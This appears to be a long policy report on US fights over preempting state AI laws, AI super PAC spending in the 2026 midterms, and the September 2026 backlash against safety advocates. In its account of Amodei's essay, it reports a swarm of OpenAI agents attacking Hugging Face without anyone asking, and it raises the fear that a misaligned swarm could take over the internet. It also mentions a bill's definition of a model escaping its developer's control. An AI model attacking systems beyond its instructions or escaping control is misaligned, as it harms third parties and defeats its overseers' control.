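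In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The change was smaller than the new name suggests, because the centre kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

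None of this affected the states, which enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to figures published by S&P Global. The opponents needed federal preemption to stop the states from passing more.

### How preemption works

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can pass a statute that explicitly overrides state rules. Courts can also decide that a federal law overrides a state one by implication, usually because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

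Some federal laws set a floor, such as the minimum wage, which states may exceed. Others set a ceiling, such as fuel-economy rules, which states may not make stricter. A moratorium is more drastic than an ordinary ceiling because it stops states from regulating without replacing their rules with a federal one.

A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, and an agency can override state law only if Congress has given it that power. Anyone who wants to permanently override state AI laws has to get a bill through Congress.

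### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later admitted that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no had she known.

A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions have to concern federal money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children online and to keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions but abandoned the deal a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium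 from the bill.

The vote count makes the opposition look more solid than it was. The moratorium lacked a majority that night, but it had well more than one supporter. Cruz voted to remove it because he had already lost without Blackburn's support, and few senators want to go on record for a measure that is going to fail.

### The coalition against preemption

Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium in May, and seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did so in June. They were concerned about deepfakes, scams, children and states' right to govern themselves. Child-safety groups feared losing the only existing rules on chatbots. Populist Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon distrusted the big technology companies and thought Washington was doing them a favour.

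Few of these people were acting out of fear of extinction. One exception was Bannon, who signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence. Some groups that do worry about catastrophe chose to talk about other things. Brad Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on catastrophic risk among other issues. When preemption came up again that winter, he called it "a massive blow to state laws safeguarding kids online" and also mentioned workers and privacy (S&P Global, 2025).

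The industry caused much of the resistance to the moratorium by trying to cancel nearly every state AI law at once. Only a handful of those laws dealt with catastrophic AI risk, and a bill that cancelled those alone would have upset a small number of advocates. The broader moratorium led parents, musicians, prosecutors and governors to oppose it too. The stronger side had accidentally widened the conflict, which Schattschneider expected the losing side to do.

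### From the defence bill to an executive order

Republican leaders tried to pass preemption again in November 2025, with Trump's public support. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Conservatives were uneasy again, and The Daily Signal, a right-wing news site, warned that the provision might void many state laws that protect children. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reports that the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without a federal framework to replace them, and that House leaders left it out of the final bill.

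Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It couldn't repeal any state law, but it told federal agencies to make such laws harder to keep:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose their share of whatever remained in a federal broadband programme after they had paid for building networks.
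- Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that wouldn't promise to stop enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state law. The theory is that a state which makes a company alter a model's truthful answers is forcing the company to deceive its customers.

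The order gives four main reasons: the race with foreign adversaries, the cost to startups of obeying fifty sets of rules, ideological bias in AI models, and state interference with interstate commerce. The only state law it names is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A draft that leaked in November contained two passages that the signed order omits. One attacked California's SB 53 as the product of "purely speculative" fears of catastrophe. The other blamed state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", which was almost exactly David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic a month earlier.

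### What the order achieved

Most of the threats were slow to take effect. In March 2026, the Commerce Department postponed its guidance on about $21 billion in leftover broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). By late September it had set and missed several more deadlines. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) lists Republicans Bill Cassidy and Susan Collins among the senators asking for the guidance. Withholding the money is an awkward way to punish states because Republican senators' constituents want it too.

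Colorado offers the strongest evidence that the pressure worked. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional racial and sexual disparities while allowing discrimination meant to promote diversity. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. But Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and Colorado had already delayed it once before Trump's order, so the lawsuit may only have sped up a change the state would have made anyway.

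Elsewhere the order discouraged few legislators. Levy reports that legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's audit law, dismissed Trump's threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent".

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

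### Influence or agreement?

The opponents of AI safety advocacy had allies in the administration. Besides Sacks, they included Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, who had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The leaked draft suggests that the opponents' quarrel with safety advocates shaped at least the first version of the order.

It is harder to show that the opponents changed anyone's mind. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the day he revoked that one. Vance, a former venture capitalist, was already warning of regulatory capture as a senator in 2024. The administration also wanted to beat China and keep investment flowing, and it would have wanted both even without the public letters about extinction.

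Events in the spring of 2026 are a better test of the accelerationists' influence, because the administration's interests then diverged from theirs. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI then began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered compulsory licences like those drug companies need. It also reports that Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models before release. On 12 June, it adds, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

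So the investors' influence had limits. The administration agreed with them while safety rules seemed like a handicap in the race with China, but that agreement weakened once a model looked like a weapon. A demonstration of what a model could do persuaded officials after three years of public warnings had failed to.

### The bills of 2026

The White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework on 20 March. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the industry liked it because it would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new regulator. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier. She wanted federal protections for children and artists in exchange for preemption.

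Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a different deal. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium but now accepted federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to take part. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

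Bullock, who works on AI safety, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but still thought it would do net harm. His objection concerns the word "specifically". In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't let states do. By the same reasoning, a law about how chatbots talk to children might be struck down if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. The draft would also have blocked whatever laws states might want from 2027 through 2029, when the dangers may be greater.

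Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the bargain in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Laws protecting minors and laws on how people use AI would survive. This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had said most safety advocates would accept.

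| | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ordinary fine | $1 million to $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Outside audit | Illinois only | Yearly, for developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | The Commerce Secretary could suspend one for up to 90 days at a time |

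The campaign to preempt state AI laws at first offered nothing in return, but it produced a bill, sponsored by three Republicans, that is stricter than the laws it would replace. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Neither the bill nor any other preemption measure has become law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) and will take control in January 2027.

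On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Companies would gain little, since they would still have to obey the strictest state. The president, who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, would also have to sign it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards lighter rules. Democrats could also wait, because without a federal law the state laws remain in force.

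## Campaign spending for and against AI regulation

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who gave them money and what they spent for or against each candidate. Nonprofits registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can pay for political advertising without naming their donors, but elections can't be their main activity. Both sides built networks that combine the two, so public filings cover much of their spending but not all of it.

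The filings give dates, amounts and targets, which is enough to test some of the predictions about what provoked the opposition, but they don't record motives.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists its first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI software company Perplexity. They announced a $100 million fund and said they would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York's legislators had just passed the RAISE Act, and California's were about to pass SB 53.

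Zac Moffatt, a Republican, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat, run the network. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto once worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods he and Moffatt were copying. In a joint statement, they warned of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and create a patchwork of regulation, and they promised to be the "counterforce".

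Leading the Future has one super PAC for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, pays for policy ads. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the nonprofit's aim as federal rather than state regulation.

The network announced more money than its filings show. At the end of 2025 it said it had $70 million on hand, but its three super PACs reported about $50 million, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, whose author Molly White runs an election-money tracker, puts the total in the filings at $80.8 million. Some of the $59 million difference may have gone to Build American AI, which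 doesn't disclose its donors, and some may have been pledged but not yet paid.

The super PAC Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that they gave half of it in 2025 and then stopped. In June 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about how the group kept reflecting on the company. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Headlines that treat Leading the Future as OpenAI's own super PAC are therefore misleading, although Brockman was one of the group's biggest donors.

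Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the campaign $25 million each. Together with the Brockmans, they supplied about $75 million of its $80.8 million, so four people provided 93 percent of the money.

It is also hard to tell where the money went. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for stricter election law, complained to the FEC about Think Big and American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the group's allegation that each sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware companies with mail-centre addresses. The filings therefore don't identify who made most of the advertisements.

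### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta set up its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists two as dormant: American Tech Excellence, with $45 million, and META California, with $20 million. Two others, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, were active, but the tracker had counted only $1.9 million of spending by all four. The $65 million in the dormant committees may still have had some effect, because a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill has to consider what Meta could spend as well as what it has spent.

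Innovation Council Action is closer to the White House, as its leader, Taylor Budowich, is a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the group plans to spend $100 million but, as a 501(c)(4), can't legally use most of it for campaigns. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, found that the group, much like Leading the Future, wanted to replace state laws with one national set of rules and defeat politicians who push for tougher regulation.

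### Public First and Anthropic's gift

Advocates of regulation responded within a few months with their own network, Public First. Late in 2025, the blogger danieleth described it in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* as a counter to Leading the Future that planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million. Two former members of Congress led it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Like Leading the Future, it has a super PAC for each party, called "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", and it also has a nonprofit, Public First Action.

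Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to organisations that opposed AI safeguards, and that it didn't want to stay uninvolved. Journalists took this to be campaign money, as the title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) shows. In April, however, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. It said so only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. In July it gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence a federal, state or local election (Anthropic, 2026).

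The boundary between education and campaigning is unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement praising Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asking voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity for tax purposes.

The restriction on Anthropic's money also limits campaign spending less than it appears to. Tax lawyers usually read the rules as letting a 501(c)(4) spend just under half its money on elections, so every dollar of Anthropic's that Public First Action spends on public education lets it spend almost a dollar from other donors on candidates. If it spent the whole $40 million on education, it could legally spend nearly $40 million from other donors on campaigns, provided it could raise that much.

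Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The company also formed AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund the PAC and may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

In April, Transformer wrote that Public First might turn out to be a "paper tiger", but supporters of regulation spent more on candidates than the industry did. By late June they had spent nearly $28 million, compared with the industry's $22 million. At the end of October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put spending by pro-AI groups at a little over $29 million. A few days later, White put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million, which would leave about $50 million for supporters of regulation. The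 two counts may not cover the same committees, so this difference is only approximate.

Much larger totals are also in circulation. Most of them measure something else:

- The $180 million in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) is what AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and nonprofits by September, whether or not anyone had spent it.
- The $237 million in Tech Oversight's *Election 2026* (2026) is what 17 committees had raised by mid-June. They had spent $54 million.
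- The $250 million that White gives for "crypto and AI" is money spent on federal races, but about $170 million of it came from crypto.

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) gives a narrower figure, reporting that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million by mid-August and spent $55.5 million of it on federal races.

### The race for New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, was the first politician Leading the Future tried to defeat. He was running for Congress in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary nearly always wins the seat. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Think Big initially spent $118,350 in late 2025. Moffatt and Vlasto accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation".

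By the vote on 23 June 2026, the network had spent over $8 million against him, and supporters of regulation had spent about twice as much to help him. Published totals for the race differ by several million dollars. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) count only the two main networks. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also counts other super PACs that favour regulation.

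| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge: two networks | not separated | not separated | $21.3 million |
| Stan: two networks | about $15 million | over $8.1 million | about $23 million |
| Rogelberg: all pro-safety super PACs and Leading the Future | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

Different figures support the largest total. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, gives a combined $105.6 million for the New York primary and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. Ohio accounts for $64.2 million and Nebraska for about $14 million, which leaves roughly $27 million for New York. The two smaller totals still differ by nearly $2 million, perhaps because Sledge and Stan assigned some committees to different networks.

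Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, who won 39 percent of the vote. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, supported Lasher with $10 million, which is not included in any of these totals. Adding it to Leading the Future's money brings outside spending to about $18 million against Bores and $19 million for him. Because outside spending was nearly even and observers had expected Lasher to win anyway, it is hard to tell from the result how effective the attack was.

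Leading the Future helped defeat a supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

But the attack may have been meant as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would campaign against anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know that they would have help. Legislators who watched this race would have learned both, so the threat is weaker than the crypto industry's was in 2024, when no comparable fund opposed it.

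Bores himself thought the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). danieleth had predicted this, reasoning that a fight between two rich super PACs makes news and that voters who notice an issue are more likely to vote on it. The effect was modest at best. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Data centres and fear of job losses were also drawing attention to AI at the time, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from campaign advertising.

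This one race also distorts national figures, making the industry look left-wing. White found that AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. About $27 million of the Democratic share comes from this primary, where even the attacks on Bores count as help for another Democrat. Rouhandeh looked only at the pro-AI groups and found that they spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

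### The retreat to safe seats

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested in July that the biggest spending might still be ahead. The two main networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future became cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Sledge's sources thought the industry had realized how much the public disliked it.

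The network's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, Rouhandeh at $4.5 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million. White's figure is the lowest although it came after Rouhandeh's, so the three probably counted different committees.

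Other groups with an interest in AI did no better. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and the Democrat kept the seat.

Public First had mixed results in the November election. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, who lost to Manny Rutinel. In Alabama it had spent $960,000 to get the Republican Rhett Marques through his primary, but he lost in November even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party. Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

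Super PACs' claims of success are hard to interpret, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by choosing easier races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how Fairshake did this. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its money had gone to candidates who lost.

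Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This was before the general election, so he was presumably thinking of the primaries and the industry's falling reputation. He also had reason to distance himself from the spending, because the president of his company, OpenAI, had just become known for withdrawing a donation.

### AI money and the Democratic landslide

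The election results don't show that AI money hurt the candidates who took it, because Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. White listed twelve competitive races with crypto or AI money that had a result by the next morning. The side with the industries' support lost nine of them. Democrats won all nine, and also won in Colorado and North Carolina, so someone who predicted a Republican loss in every race would have been right in eleven of the twelve without knowing who paid for the advertisements.

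The crypto industry's results support the same conclusion. Its super PACs spent more than $170 million, and *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes several high-profile losses. The largest was in Ohio, where they spent $64 million but failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, two years after a smaller sum had seemed to help remove him. The industry lost because it had mainly backed Republicans in a Democratic year, not because it had become much less popular since 2024.

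If voters were punishing the AI industry in particular, we would expect Republicans backed by Leading the Future to have done worse than Republicans backed by Public First. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A fair test would compare the swing to the Democrats in those races with the swing in similar places where neither network spent anything, but too few contested races had much AI money to make that comparison.

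Graham's loss in South Carolina is the strongest evidence that super PAC support hurts candidates, since the state usually elects Republicans and Andrews made data centres an issue. But super PACs often spend most on allies who are already struggling, so Graham might have lost by more without the money.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in several important races, and voters rejected data centres in local ballot measures on the same night. This is evidence about the anti-AI backlash, but it doesn't show that voters had accepted the advocates' warnings about extinction or cared which candidates wanted frontier models audited.

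### What the filings suggest about the cause

Judging by its timing, Leading the Future was more likely a response to state legislation than to the public warnings. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out in the spring of 2023, more than two years before the network started. By August 2025, New York had passed a strict bill, California was close to passing a milder one, and the Senate had just refused to block either. The network's first target was a legislator who had written one of these bills. When Andreessen and Horowitz gave more money in the spring of 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked the gift to the "growing patchwork of state rules".

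Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the fight might not have happened if Anthropic hadn't tried to advance such laws. His trade group had lobbied against several of them, so he had a reason to blame Anthropic. But he was objecting to Anthropic's support for legislation, and he might have objected to the same support from a company that never mentioned extinction.

The election calendar also explains some of the timing. People who want to influence a midterm election usually start raising money the year before, and in 2024 many of the same people were busy with crypto. Andreessen and Horowitz had already promised in July 2024 to support or oppose politicians based on how they treated startups. The two might have created a group like Leading the Future for 2026 anyway, though they would have needed opponents to spend money against.

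The best evidence that the warnings provoked the spending is that the founders, Moffatt and Vlasto, spoke of a "vast force", which sounds more like a movement than a few state bills. But most of their accusations were about policy, and they didn't mention predictions of doom. The warnings may also have mattered indirectly, by raising public concern that helped Bores and Scott Wiener pass the bills that then prompted the spending. Campaign filings can't rule this out, because they don't show which bills legislators would have passed if the advocates had stayed quiet.

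After the first few months, each side's spending became a reason for the other to spend. Anthropic justified its gift by pointing to the money behind its opponents. On 30 June 2026, a week after Bores lost, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the organisers credited a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Fundraisers have an interest in saying this, but the timing supports their claim that the industry's campaign drove donors to its opponents.

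## The campaign against AI safety advocates in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post reached a far larger audience than earlier warnings from AI company employees, and within a week President Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Publicity rose suddenly and on a known date, which makes September 2026 the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether publicity provokes opposition.

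### The resignation

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he criticized the companies' safety work as too weak for the pressure they were under, not as fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon didn't think private companies should decide alone whether to continue.

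Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Other insiders had said much the same to smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's had over 115 million by the day after he wrote it. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people saw it, but the gap is still very large.

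Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. One is that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry. The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. A lucky early boost can start such a cascade. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon had "stumbled into" a powder keg.

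The attention spread beyond X. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research suggesting that the salience of AI rose more in one week than in the whole previous year, though from a low base.

### Amodei's essay and the response in Congress

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate's version of the moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty.

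On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive joined the calls for slower development of more capable models with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. His second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, might be able to take over the entire internet.

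He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
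3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei said that pacing didn't mean halting. He thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would be very useful now. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

Advocates had gained publicity twice in five days. Coxon had posted a warning, and Amodei, the head of a leading company, had published an essay asking for rules. His main rivals supported the request.

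### The reply

The first attacks came before Amodei's essay. On 10 September the conservative website Townhall published Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*. According to its full headline, the story had become "a lot more complicated". The same week, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that they linked the alarm to the election season and to the threat open-source AI poses to the big laboratories.

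Trump's first response, on 13 September, was fairly mild. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he posted six times on his social network, Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster", compared fear of AI to the Russia investigation and to climate change, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast, and told the audience over the speaker that robots would not take over.

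Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is reasonable, but its premise contradicts his ally Sacks, who had spent a year arguing that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it.

An account belonging to the Pentagon's technology office also posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared it. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an administration campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

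The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* and say its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House. The memo claims that effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and possible machine minds over Americans. It names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the network's builders. It also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, but doesn't tie any of these directly to Dario Amodei.

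Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists, though they have close ties to the movement through early staff and investors. The memo contains little about whether AI is dangerous, and its purpose is to make conservatives dislike the people who say it is. Meyer and Staggenborg's theory predicts that opposition lasts longer when opponents can turn a dispute into a clash of values, and the memo's material on shrimp and abortion is an attempt to do that. Contempt for effective altruism also extends beyond the right. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

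### Ten thousand tweets

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, tried to find out who was behind the attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared. All nine had been around for a long time but spiked just after Coxon resigned.

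Johnston concluded that much of the campaign came from people friendly to the AI industry. The most active accounts included those of people connected with the White House, the *All-In* podcast, Andreessen Horowitz, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left who think the warnings are corporate hype.

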